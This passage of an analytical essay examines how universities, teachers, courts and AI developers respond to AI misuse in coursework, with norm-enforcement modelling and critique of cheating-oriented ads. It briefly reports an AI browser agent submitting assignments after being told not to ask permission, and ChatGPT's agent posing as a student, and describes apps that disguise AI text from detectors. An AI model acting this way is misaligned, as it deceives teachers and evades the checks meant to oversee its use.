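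In an Australian Financial Review article reposted by the blog AI in Higher Ed (2025), the university said it had "essentially banned the banning of AI". It gave two reasons: "restricting AI is unenforceable when students are not in front of us", and students need to learn to work with AI. The deputy vice-chancellor, Joanne Wright, also stressed the second reason to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

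Neither reason depends on how many students cheat. If staff can't check whether a student used a chatbot at home, they can't enforce the ban, whether two in ten students break it or nine in ten do. But the university also made a claim about how common AI use is, saying in the same article that it would assume students are using AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* describes AI as "quickly becoming ubiquitous".

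The new rule also changed what counts as misuse, which in open assignments now means failing to acknowledge AI use. A Sydney student who has a chatbot draft an open assignment and acknowledges it breaks no rule, but might have broken one in 2024. Surveys taken before and after the change could therefore show a large drop in "cheating with AI" even if students kept working the same way.

Some universities have kept their rules but given up one way of enforcing them. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin had estimated a false alarm rate of 1%, and Vanderbilt had run 75,000 papers through Turnitin's software the year before, so even at that rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers. Vanderbilt turned it off because of its errors, which would be the same however many students misused AI.

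Employers have also changed their minds. In early 2025 the AI developer Anthropic asked job applicants not to use AI assistants in their applications, because it wanted to judge how they wrote without help. That July it started to let them polish their CVs and cover letters with its chatbot, Claude, though it still kept AI out of live interviews unless it told candidates otherwise. Anthropic explained that its staff use Claude every day and that it wanted people who work well with AI. (An AI company has more reason than most to welcome AI in applications, so it is a poor guide to what other employers will do.)

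### Bringing the work back into the room

Schoolteachers have mostly taken the opposite approach. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reports on a nationally representative NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American teachers. Because of AI, about four in ten had required more work by hand, and four in ten more work in class. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, now has students do all their lab work in front of her and gives homework much less weight. She also used to give extra credit for beach cleanups based on a photograph, but stopped when her son showed her how easily AI could fake one.

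Naber didn't need to know how many students had faked a photograph, because she could no longer verify any student's photograph. Christa Corricelli, a special education teacher, describes a different kind of reasoning. She often hears teachers reject an assignment because "they're just going to use AI", which is a prediction about students in general.

The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) found teachers across the United States reducing or dropping homework. John Singleton, an economist at the University of Rochester, called it "insane" to assign short essays now, because a class of 25 would hand in 25 AI-written essays. Al Rabanera, who teaches mathematics in California, now assigns posters and design challenges in class instead of problem sets that students can paste into a chatbot. He starts each new course by telling students that he knows they use AI.

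Some of these teachers could point to better evidence than their own impressions. The 74 describes a study led by Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, of 3.2 million mathematics problems on the learning platform ALEKS over a decade. Students can copy a word problem straight into a chatbot, but a problem that makes them work on a graph on the platform is much harder to hand over. After ChatGPT came out, high school students spent 31% less time on word problems relative to graph problems, and college students 27% less. Under supervision, without AI, the difference vanished. The odds of getting such word problems right when tested also fell by 25%. (If 60% of students used to get a problem right, about 53% would now.)

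This evidence comes from behaviour, so it doesn't depend on anyone confessing. But it doesn't show what share of students paste in problems, because a few who finish in seconds and many who save a little time can produce the same average. It also doesn't show what each teacher allowed.

The University of Málaga in Spain gave oral exams more weight from autumn 2026. *90 per cent of the work Malaga University students submit* (Stuber, 2026) reports that the university's internal surveys for the previous year found clear evidence of AI in 90% of submitted work. This figure measures AI use, which Stuber notes doesn't always imply fraud. Sara Robles, the dean of philosophy and arts, argued for the change because the university relies heavily on written text to assess students. Her argument would hold even if all of them had used AI with permission.

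Courts have had the strongest basis for acting. They don't need to know how many lawyers cite fictitious cases, because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had relied on judgments that didn't exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and warned that guidance alone had not been enough to prevent such misuse.

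### Saying so in mathematics

Mathematicians have made disclosing AI use normal faster than most professions have. Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclose AI contributions (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, November 2026). The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, recommends disclosing AI use in research. Ochigame told Gizmodo that this might be the declaration's easiest recommendation to carry out. Sloman reported in Scientific American that the International Mathematical Union planned to endorse the declaration.

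The concerns behind it include who gets credit, who answers for mistakes, and AI companies using mathematicians' work without their consent, and have little to do with cheating. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a practical problem for journals, whose editorial boards are inundated with AI-written papers.

Admitting AI use harms a mathematician less than a student, probably because readers can check a proof whoever wrote it. A course essay is supposed to show what the student can do, so a student who admits that a chatbot wrote it is admitting that it fails at its purpose. The theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a researcher writes a paper by email with a student who seems to do half the work, then finds that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning its answers.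 The blog argues that the student should be removed from the list of authors, though it would feel strange to publish the paper as the researcher's work alone. Someone who openly uses a released model should disclose what it did but needn't list its developer as an author.

Elsewhere in research, AI use is much more common than disclosure. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* collects estimates that AI helped with 9 to 16% of computer science papers in 2023 and 2024, while fewer than 3% included a disclosure. In a survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI on manuscripts and 14% had disclosed it.

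Open disclosure can also show that AI use is common without suggesting that hiding it is common. When half of new papers declare AI use, a young mathematician learns that both using AI and declaring it are common. Someone who reads a headline about secret cheating learns only that hiding it is common.

### What the stated reasons rest on

| Change | Reason given | Kind of ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney allows AI in unsupervised work (2025) | Staff can't enforce a ban; graduates need the skill | Practical, with an assumption that students use AI |
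| Vanderbilt turns off its detector (2023) | It would accuse honest students | Detector error |
| Anthropic lets applicants use AI (2025) | Its own staff use AI daily | Relevance to the job |
| American teachers move work into class (2026) | They can't verify homework, or expect AI to write it | Partly practical, partly perception |
| Málaga gives oral exams more weight (2026) | 90% of work shows signs of AI | Measured use, not misuse |
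| High Court in London refers lawyers to regulators (2025) | The lawyers cited cases that don't exist | Misuse proved in individual cases |
| Mathematicians recommend disclosure (2026) | Credit, accountability and consent | Not about misuse |

Most of these institutions could have given the same reasons if misuse were rare, so their decisions don't depend on the claim that everyone cheats and are easier to defend than that claim. A university that wants oral exams, for example, can say that it has no other way to tell who wrote an essay.

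### Why a rule that most people break loses its force

Sydney's argument about enforcement has a more general version, in which the number of rule-breakers does matter. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models rules that depend partly on ordinary people reporting one another. The authorities in this model end up with too few informants, rather than too few officers as in Granovetter's point about riots.

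Each person in the model chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meets a partner at random. The law sets a limit on the behaviour. The government only sometimes discovers what a pair did. When it doesn't, a partner who has kept the law can report one who hasn't. She has reason to, because the other's conduct harms her and working with someone who behaves so differently also makes her worse off. A partner who has broken the law can't report anyone, because the authorities would probably look at her conduct too.

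For students working in pairs on a project, a simplified version gives

chance of a penalty = g + (1 − g) × r × (1 − s)

where g is the chance that staff find out for themselves, s is the share of students who break the rule, and r is the chance that an honest partner reports what she sees. Acemoglu and Jackson's honest partners always report, so r is 1. Students are probably far more reluctant, so the last column assumes that only one in ten would. Both columns set g at 5%.

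| Share who break the rule | Chance of a penalty if every honest partner reports | Chance if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 6.0% |

When honest students report rule-breakers, the rule is strong while few people break it and collapses when most do. Each new rule-breaker also means one fewer informant, which makes it safer for others to join in, so rule-breaking keeps spreading. When honest students seldom report anyone, the rule is weak from the start, so further rule-breaking weakens it little. How much this matters for AI therefore depends on whether students report one another and whether they see one another's AI use.

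In this model, people act on their expectations. If 20% of students break the rule and honest partners report, the chance of a penalty is 81%. A student who wrongly believes that 90% break it will estimate her risk at 14.5%. So a false claim that everyone misuses AI could weaken a rule that still works. Acemoglu and Jackson assume that people's expectations are correct, so they don't study such mistakes. As with an overstretched integrity office, the mistake may not last, because some students who make it will get caught.

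Very strict rules can cause the same collapse. Suppose that 10% of a class have chatbots write their essays and another 50% use AI only to fix their grammar. If the rule forbids AI writing, 90% of the class can report an offender. If it forbids all AI, only 40% can, and with full reporting the essay-writers' chance of a penalty falls from 90.5% to 43%. Total bans are common. In the Michigan survey, 61% of students had met one. Acemoglu and Jackson find that abruptly tightening a law that conflicts with existing behavior causes widespread law-breaking, while gradual tightening can change the norm. In a shorter account, they give the example of smoking bans, which began with restaurants and cinemas and only later reached private offices.

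They also show that an overly strict law against one thing can stop the law against another from working. A student who has broken the grammar rule, for example, would take a risk by reporting a classmate who buys essays.

The courts are almost the opposite case, because a lawyer's opponent reads every citation, gains from exposing a false one, and usually has nothing to hide. In *Ayinde*, the other side's lawyers couldn't find the cited cases. Even if most lawyers used AI carelessly, a fictitious case would still be easy to catch, and the rule against citing one would keep much of its force.

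Most students say they don't break rules against using AI. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes an Edinburgh Napier University survey of more than 6,000 students in the United Kingdom. Among those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they wouldn't use it for an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it most of the time or always when they knew it was forbidden. The list experiments found that students understate such misuse, so the true figures are likely to be worse. Still, perhaps a quarter or a third of students sometimes break the rule, which is far from universal misuse.

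### Lecturers and students misjudge each other

Lecturers tend to think students use AI more than students report. *Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 236 teachers and students at German universities about six tasks that both groups do, such as writing, coding and translating. Each group also guessed the other's answers. Students earned money for accurate guesses, and teachers earned a donation to charity.

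When teachers and students guessed how often the other group used AI, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average guess was about one point away from what that group reported. For the share of the work that AI did, from 0 to 100, the average guess was off by 26 points. These averages don't show whether the guesses were too high or too low, but Albers and colleagues report that teachers consistently guessed too high. Students also guessed too high, apparently because they projected their own level of use onto teachers.

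The researchers had expected teachers to guess better because they see the work of many students, but the teachers didn't. If students underreported their use, though, the teachers' guesses were more accurate than they appear. Albers and colleagues suggest that students who overestimate their teachers' use may also feel more justified in using AI themselves, an excuse that Sykes and Matza called condemning the condemners.

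A study by researchers in Manchester and the Basque Country also found that many lecturers greatly overestimate how intensively students use AI, according to a November 2026 report by the news agency pressetext, *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen*. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026) suggests a reason. In a survey at one institution, staff knowledge of AI varied so much that many staff would have struggled to tell whether students were using it well. It was not at all clear to students which uses were appropriate. In a University of Gothenburg survey of 541 students and 128 teachers, many students were also unsure what counted as ethical.

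Students who are unsure what is allowed may not ask, because asking can look like an admission. *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI* (Söken, 2026) quotes a student who said that nobody wanted to ask in case the teacher called it cheating, so people used AI "on the down low". A lecturer who hears no questions may conclude that students have something to hide.

### What suspicion costs honest students

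Nearly six in ten teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll said AI was eroding trust between teachers and students. A teacher who cited the poll in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described reading an astute opening line in a student's paper, then spending 15 minutes with various tools trying to find out whether AI had written it. Good writing attracts this suspicion most. The International Center for Academic Integrity described research in which instructors were poor at identifying ChatGPT's answers even when they felt sure, and the better students' essays were often harder to tell from ChatGPT's.

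AI detectors don't solve the problem of misuse. In a 2025 survey of American teachers cited by Fortune (2026), 43% used them regularly. Fortune also cites a study of 14 detectors in which the worst one wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts as AI. Overall, the detectors mistook about 20% of AI texts for human work. That rose to 52% when someone had edited the text by hand and 71% when software had paraphrased it.

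If 20 students in a class of 100 hand in AI text and a detector wrongly flags 10% of honest work, it will flag 8 of the 80 honest students, however many of the other 20 it catches.

| What the 20 do with the AI text | Of the 20, flagged | Honest students among all those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it in as it is | 16 | 33% |
| Edit it by hand | 9.6 | 45% |
| Paraphrase it with software | 5.8 | 58% |

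As misusers take more care, a larger share of the accusations falls on honest students. A lecturer who believes that misuse is nearly universal won't notice this. If she thinks 80 of the 100 students use AI text, she will expect the detector to flag 64 of them and only 2 honest students, so she will think a flagged student is 97% likely to be guilty. If only 20 students actually misuse AI, the probability is 67% at best.

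False accusations can harm students. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes a student named Stevens who denied the charge, went through six months of misconduct proceedings and appeals, and lost a scholarship because of the effect on her grades. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at school near Washington, said that teachers had falsely accused her over three assignments in one year. The National Education Policy Center reports that Tim Gorichanaz of Drexel University found that many accused students expected to have to work "defensively" afterwards, and one considered recording the screen while writing.

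An opinion article in Times Higher Education cites a study in which 62% of students felt that lecturers automatically suspected them, and 57% had hidden AI use that they believed was legitimate. This is a problem for any rule that asks students to acknowledge AI use, because if declaring permitted use attracts suspicion, honest students have a reason not to declare it, as workers do.

Suspicion also weakens one reason for students not to misuse AI. Honest students can normally expect to avoid punishment, but a student who thinks she may be accused either way has less to lose by using a chatbot.

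### Does permission recognise reality or certify it?

Universities have good reason to permit AI in unsupervised work. A ban that staff can't enforce mostly restricts students who would have behaved well anyway, as some Middlebury students complained. Lifting the ban ends false accusations over those assignments and lets students ask questions about AI without seeming to confess. It also fits Acemoglu and Jackson's model if the university keeps a narrower rule that it can enforce, as Sydney did by supervising its secure assessments.

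The case against allowing AI is that a rule change also signals what is acceptable. Deutchman and colleagues found that people infer approval from what is common, and an official rule makes that approval explicit. When Sydney said it would assume students use AI, it told them that the behaviour was common, and its new rule told them that the university accepted it. Students may carry that attitude over to courses and workplaces that still forbid AI. Allowing AI protects honest students who want to use it, but it doesn't protect those who don't, and it can increase the pressure on them to use it to keep up. One student quoted by the International Center for Academic Integrity feared that the grades of people who don't use AI would suffer "if it becomes normal".

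However, stricter rules can also make misuse seem normal. Rabanera assigns less work that a chatbot can do, which makes misuse harder, but he also starts every course by telling the class that he knows they use AI. When Málaga explained its oral exams, it gave students and newspapers a figure of 90%, which became a headline. So whether a rule change makes misuse seem normal depends at least as much on the institution's stated reason as on whether the rule gets stricter or looser.

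Comparing how often students break AI rules in supervised or AI-free courses before and after their university allows AI elsewhere would settle the question. Until someone does this, the safer course for an institution is probably to allow AI where it can't check, supervise enough work to know what students can do alone, and give the practical reason for both. It can truthfully say that it can't tell who wrote work done at home, which implies nothing about what other students are doing. Some evidence suggests that the wording of the AI policy matters less than the work itself. *Trained to stop learning* (Dickinson and Marshall, 2026) concludes from research on students that the design of assessments decides whether they use AI to learn or just to produce something to hand in. The University of the Basque Country's *A study disproves claim that AI use directly triggers plagiarism* likewise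 argues that encouraging integrity and motivation would do more than banning the tools.

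## Do AI developers' messages reinforce the norm or counter it?

Some of AI companies' messages to students reinforce the norm of misuse, and others counter it. The largest developers present AI use as normal but disapprove of letting a chatbot do a student's thinking. Some smaller companies have advertised that AI can do coursework, and one added that other students already use it for that.

We can sort these messages by what a student would learn from each one about how common misuse is (the descriptive norm) and whether anyone approves of it (the injunctive norm).

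| Message | What she may conclude about how common misuse is | What she may conclude about approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newsletter on the "cheating panic" | Rarer than she thought | Using AI to learn is fine |
| Study and learning modes | Little, except that many people want quick answers | The company disapproves of shortcuts |
| Free plans before exams | Nothing about misuse, but nearly everyone seems to use AI | The company approves of AI use, whatever her lecturer's rules |
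| Ads in which AI does coursework | Common | Fellow students approve, though lecturers don't |
| Apps that disguise AI text | Common enough to support a market | Getting caught is the only problem |
| Reports on malicious use | It keeps happening | The company disapproves and closes accounts |

These are predictions from norm research. They don't rest on any observed change in what students do after seeing the messages.

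### A newsletter about boring, responsible use

OpenAI's education newsletter has come closest to telling students that misuse is rarer than they think. It ran *The AI cheating panic is loud*, a guest post by Parker Jones, a student at Cal Poly in California who belongs to OpenAI's ChatGPT Lab. The post describes interviews with more than 50 Cal Poly students. Almost all of them used ChatGPT, typically to ask follow-up questions about a lecture, understand assignment instructions or get help with a homework problem. One compared it to "24-7 office hours".

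Most of these students thought they used AI responsibly but didn't think the same of a "generic" Cal Poly student. Jones's explanation is that students know what their friends do but rely on headlines for everyone else, and that the headlines go unchallenged because "no one is comparing notes" about the dull, honest uses. If Jones is right, this is pluralistic ignorance. The explanation also fits Zhu and Molnar's survey, in which people thought that those close to them used chatbots for messages less than the public did.

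The interviews can't show that the headlines are wrong, though. Jones asked classmates directly to check the public story, but students who have cheated have little reason to admit it to a classmate who is interviewing them. The list experiments suggest that many students hide their cheating even from researchers.

Jones also asked whether use was responsible, which is different from whether a rule allowed it. Getting help with one homework problem, or having ChatGPT edit an essay, is misuse in a course that bans AI, and such bans are common. A student in such a course who reads in the newsletter that nearly all students use ChatGPT, and do so responsibly, could reasonably take that as a reason to ignore the ban. So a message meant to counter the belief that everyone cheats may still increase misuse, because it makes breaking a strict rule look like a normal way to study.

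OpenAI has an obvious interest in the newsletter's conclusion, since universities are unlikely to buy a product that they regard as a cheating machine.

### Chatbots that ask questions back

Between April and August 2025, three of the largest developers each released a chatbot mode that teaches instead of simply answering. Anthropic released Learning mode on 2 April. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education* (2025), Claude in this mode might ask "How would you approach this problem?" instead of giving the solution. OpenAI released study mode on 29 July, and Google released Guided Learning on 6 August.

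OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all plainly disapproved of shortcuts. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) gives the aim as helping students "learn something—not just finish something". *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature* (Langreo, 2025) reports that Leah Belsky, who runs OpenAI's education business, said "learning requires friction". Google wrote that AI is "not about just getting an answer", and Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* puts conceptual understanding ahead of "convenient shortcuts". OpenAI's announcement did not say how many students take shortcuts, so it avoided the old Petrified Forest sign's mistake of presenting misbehavior as common.

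But the modes are optional. Students can turn study mode on and off during a conversation, which OpenAI listed as a feature, so it restrains only students who want it to. At launch it was a set of written instructions to the existing model, and OpenAI warned that its behaviour might be inconsistent. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT ‘study mode’ feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said cheating needed a "holistic" approach from universities and technology companies, which spreads the responsibility widely.

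A message doesn't need enforcement to work. The park sign with the lowest theft rate only asked visitors not to take wood, but it stood at the entrance to the path, where every visitor passed it just before reaching the wood. A student who opens ChatGPT with an essay due doesn't see a July 2025 blog post there, and she has to choose study mode herself.

OpenAI's version for teenagers is closer to the sign. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes "responsible homework reminders" for users aged 13 to 17. When a teenager appears to be trying to shortcut an assignment, ChatGPT can redirect them to Study Mode. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. OpenAI says AI "should support learning, not shortcut it".

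The advantage of these reminders over university-wide emails is that only people who seem to be taking a shortcut see them. Medway's council tax letter, which raised payment, went only to people who were already late, while Lambeth's line about the 96% who pay went to everyone and backfired. A teenager who never asks ChatGPT for her homework answers won't be told that others do. How well this works depends on how often the system recognises a shortcut, and OpenAI gave no figure for that. Most of the evidence on misuse concerns undergraduates, and most of them are too old for the teenage version.

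OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to discourage shortcuts, because both sell plans to whole educational institutions, and these customers are worried. The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (2025) cites a nationwide survey by the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology in which more than 70% of teachers said AI made them doubt whether students' work was their own.

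### Free in time for finals

The same companies also compete for student users, and exam season is a good time to attract them. In April 2025, OpenAI made its $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan free for college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May. The slogan was "Here to help you through finals", according to The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat*. The Malketeer's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free to Students in Exam-Season Blitz* called the promotion OpenAI's first major brand campaign.

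A student can revise with ChatGPT honestly, and the slogan doesn't approve of cheating. But in a statement on the offer, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT Plus free for millions of college students*, Belsky said that students "face enormous pressure to learn faster", which appeals to the fear of losing out.

Google sent both kinds of message in one announcement. In *Bringing the best of AI to college students for free*, its chief executive, Pichai (2025), offered students in five countries a free year of the AI Pro plan. He promoted Google's most capable model as giving "quick homework and writing help", but in the section on Guided Learning he wrote that getting an answer wasn't the point. That was in August 2025. Two months later, Google opened *Bringing Gemini to students in Australia for free* (2025) with "Exam season is upon us".

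Google's language had changed a little by the next year. On 19 August 2026 it again offered American students a free year, and students in over 140 other markets a cheaper plan. *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us* (Shen, 2026) promotes flashcards, practice quizzes and study notebooks, and doesn't mention help with homework or writing. The commercial motive is the same. Google starts charging American students $19.99 a month when the free year ends unless they cancel. Engadget read the offer as an attempt to gain users for Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google is giving college students a free year of AI Pro*.

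Companies also have reason to tell people how many others use AI. OpenAI called ChatGPT "one of the most widely used learning tools in the world" when it announced study mode. After offering free access to 100,000 scientists and engineers in July 2026, it soon added that it had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 places (OpenAI, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Both statements concern open, lawful use. But in experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, parents offered more money for an AI plan when they believed that more teenagers used AI. A developer can therefore profit from the belief that everyone uses AI even if it opposes cheating, and many readers don't distinguish between using AI and cheating with it.

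Some of the promotion comes from other students. The Verge reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, paid people $20 for each American student they got to download its browser, Comet. Anthropic recruited "Claude Campus Ambassadors" when it launched its Learning mode. If Granovetter is right that people give more weight to friends than to strangers, a classmate's recommendation should do more than a slogan to make AI use seem normal. The classmate may also not repeat the company's advice about using it responsibly.

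Universities sometimes offer AI tools themselves. On 19 November 2026 the University of California announced that it would give more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff free access to ChatGPT for a year, under a contract costing $1.2 million, or about $2 a person. Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, reports that faculty leaders thought the university had rushed the deal. A student whose university gives her ChatGPT, even while her lecturer bans it, gets a stronger signal of approval than any developer could send alone.

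### What "peers" do with Comet

Perplexity went further than free offers and advertised its Comet browser as a way for students to get schoolwork done for them. Comet contains an agent that can click through a website and complete tasks by itself. In a Facebook ad released in early October 2025, a "student" said that his "peers" had Comet do their multiple-choice homework. In an Instagram ad from the same day, an actor told students that the browser could take quizzes for them, adding, "But I'm not the one telling you this."

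Other examples come from screenshots that academics posted. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) describes one in which a student mixes a drink while, as the caption puts it, "Comet wrote a whole assignment for me." Another read "Shh… we're giving you our 4.0 GPA secret". (Plagiarism Today couldn't find the drink video itself and thought that Perplexity might have removed it.)

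In *An Open Letter to Perplexity AI*, Watkins noticed that many of the ads for the Comet browser followed a common script. A student gets an email from a professor warning the class about AI and notices that the professor used Comet to send it. After the ad describes the browser's features and popularity, the student calls the professor a hypocrite and promises to cheat or get even.

That script contains two of the ways that believing everyone misuses AI can lead to misuse. Comet's popularity suggests that using it is normal, and the professor's hypocrisy provides the excuse that Sykes and Matza called condemning the condemners. The "Shh" in the ads implied that lecturers wouldn't approve. The ads offered the approval of other students instead, which norm research suggests counts most with students who care more about their friends' opinions than their teachers'.

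Watkins, who had liked Perplexity, distinguishes its Comet ads from OpenAI's finals offer and Google's free year. The distinction is fair because the ads showed students how to get out of their coursework, while a free plan lets students decide how to use it.

Perplexity's replies to complaints were less clear than its ads. A developer posted a 16-second clip of Comet finishing a Coursera assignment and tagged the company. The chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, answered, "Absolutely don't do this." Fortune (2025) treated this as a public reprimand, whereas The Verge called it a quip and noted that the clip showed what the company's ads promoted. Srinivas also reposted the clip, so his followers saw a working demonstration along with the disapproval.

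A spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, then told The Verge that "every learning tool since the abacus has been used for cheating", and that cheaters "ultimately only cheat themselves". The first remark suggests that cheating is universal and always has been. The second disapproves of it, but so mildly that it could serve as an excuse, because a student who harms only herself has no victim. (Sykes and Matza's term for that is denial of injury.)

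By June 2026 Perplexity's position had changed. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said the company had dropped an advertising agency that had "taken liberties" and had reminded its partners to promote responsible uses. The Oman Observer published his comments in *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report by Dana Goldstein.

Perplexity had commercial reasons both to run the ads and to retreat from them. When the ads ran, it was the fourth-largest chatbot, with 6.6% of the market, and Comet was competing with Google's Chrome. But professors also used Perplexity, and Watkins urged universities not to buy Comet. Australia bans advertising academic cheating services, and the integrity researcher Guy Curtis thought the drink ad might break that law.

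### A button, a refusal and a shrug

A product's design can suggest what is normal without any advertising. In September 2025 Google was testing a "homework help" button in Chrome that ran an image search on whatever part of the page a student selected, including a quiz question on Canvas, the online platform where many American students do their coursework. Like the park sign, the button appeared at the moment of decision, but instead of discouraging misconduct, its name implied that looking up a quiz answer counts as getting help. Teachers complained, and Google paused the test. It told The Verge that students value tools that help them understand things visually.

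AI agents sometimes refuse to complete assignments, which is the clearest disapproval a product can give because only the person trying to cheat sees it. But the refusals were inconsistent in 2025. Anna Mills, a college English teacher, got OpenAI's Atlas browser to submit assignments by telling it not to ask for permission. A student who is refused one day and gets a finished essay the next is likely to conclude that the refusal was a glitch.

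The instructional designer Yun Moh showed Instructure, the company behind Canvas, a video in which ChatGPT's agent introduced itself as him to complete an assignment meant to help classmates get to know each other. He asked the company to block such agents. Nearly a month later, executives replied that the future of education was "too important to be stalled by the fear of misuse". The company also told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents".

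That second statement may be true, since Instructure can't control software on a student's own computer. Saying so in public still makes misuse seem less risky to students, as Sydney's admission that it couldn't enforce a ban did. But Sydney changed its rules at the same time, so its students were no longer breaking them, whereas Canvas carries courses from thousands of lecturers who still have the old rules.

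### Apps sold on cheating, and apps sold on hiding it

Cluely used cheating as its slogan, and in April 2025 it raised $5.3 million with a tool that it said would let people cheat on "literally everything". Columbia University had suspended its co-founder, Roy Lee, over a tool he built for cheating in job interviews (Morris (2025), in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*). According to 404 Media's *The man who wants AI to help you cheat on everything*, when a reporter asked about the slogan, Lee called it "a viral hook" and questioned whether the product enabled cheating. He compared the product to a better version of ChatGPT's voice mode.

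So the slogan was a way to get attention, and it is poor evidence that many people want to cheat on everything. Cluely's sales figures were also poor evidence. *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits Lying About $7M Revenue Numbers Last Year* (Speak, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Lee admitted the $7 million in annual revenue he had claimed the previous summer was false. By then the company had moved towards selling software that takes notes in meetings. An article that used Cluely's success to show how normal cheating had become would have been repeating the company's marketing.

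Some companies sell tools for hiding AI use. Besides humanizers, these include "autotypers", which feed AI text slowly into a document so that its version history seems to show ordinary typing if a lecturer checks it. One autotyper, Dripwriter, advertises "believable typos and fixes". Similar promotion dates back to at least 2023, when researchers found essay services claiming in ads on TikTok and Meta's platforms that they could fool anti-cheating software, according to *Illegal ads for AI-powered essay mills are invading social media*. TikTok removed the ads the researchers had found there.

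The videos promoting these apps seem likely to affect two beliefs. A viewer may conclude that misuse is more common than she had thought, since there would be little reason to sell a tool that disguises AI text if few people needed one. She may also come away thinking that she probably won't get caught. A lecturer's warnings about AI detectors could then make matters worse if they prompt her to look for ways around the detectors.

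Grammarly sells lecturers a tool that checks a document's history for signs of AI, and it sells students tools that write text from scratch, humanize it and replace phrases that might trigger a detector. It advises students to cite AI use, but it also ran a TikTok post that began, "Detect AI text — it's 2026, after all," and invited students to "choose edits that feel true to you". The opening line conveys a small descriptive norm, since it implies that everybody has AI text in their essays by now. GPTZero started as an AI detector but can now also write a whole paper with citations, and The Next Web reported that a marketer promoted it on TikTok by posing as a teaching assistant.

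Companies like these benefit from the belief that everyone cheats, because it leads universities to buy detectors and makes honest students worried enough to pay $10 to $20 a month to check their own essays for false alarms.

George Cusack, who directs academic AI initiatives at Carleton College in Minnesota, finds the openly dishonest apps "less problematic than the ones marketed as 'help'". Norm research gives some support for that view. A student who installs an app called a cheating tool knows she is breaking a rule and needs an excuse. If the developer calls the same service "help", she may never think about the rule, and she will probably deny having cheated when surveyed.

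### Reassuring percentages

Developers sometimes use numbers to show that misuse is limited. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at Superhuman, which makes Grammarly, told The New York Times that cheating has always existed and estimated that it makes up only 10% of students' AI use. Her estimate is a share of uses, not of students, so it could be correct even if every student cheats. If 100 students each used AI 20 times a month, 10% would be 200 of their 2,000 uses. Ten students could be cheating every time they use AI, or all 100 could be cheating twice a month.

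Reports based on chat logs have the same limitation, because they count conversations. Anthropic's 2025 study of students' conversations with Claude also put technical explanations and solutions to assignments in a single category, which made up about a third of the chats. That category includes both students who want to understand a proof and students who want to copy it. A newspaper could report that students seek answers in a third of their chats, a university's press office could report that students mostly use AI to learn, and both would have the figures right. The company that publishes such a report chooses the categories, so it has a good deal of influence over what people conclude, whether or not it intends to.

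It is harder to tell whether reports on malicious use reinforce the norm or counter it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how scammers, hackers and propagandists have used their models, and they usually stress that they closed the accounts or that more people use the models for protection than for harm. Publishing the cases helps other companies defend themselves, but it also lets the developer present itself as vigilant and advertise how capable its models are. Readers may remember the abuse better than the enforcement, just as some visitors to the park may have remembered the 14 tons of stolen wood.

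These reports probably have little effect on whether students misuse AI in coursework. A student who reads about a fraud ring learns nothing about what her classmates do, and the fact that a developer closed a scammer's account gives her no reason to think it would tell her university about an essay.

### How could anyone tell what the messages do?

Even if students who saw the Comet ads went on to misuse AI more than students who hadn't, it would be hard to tell whether the norm was the cause. The ads told viewers what their "peers" did, but they also showed them a browser that completes homework, which viewers might have used even if they thought nobody else did. Perplexity probably also aimed the ads at people who were likely to want the browser. To isolate the effect of the norm, an advertiser would have to show random groups of students the same demonstration with and without the line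 about peers. Comparing downloads between the groups would show whether the line increased them, but not how students used the browser.

Chatbot developers could run a more useful test because they can see what users ask for next. OpenAI could give one random group of teenagers no homework reminder, a second a request to work through the problem, and a third the same request plus a true statement about how many others do so. It could then count how many in each group switched to Study Mode and how many asked for the answer again.

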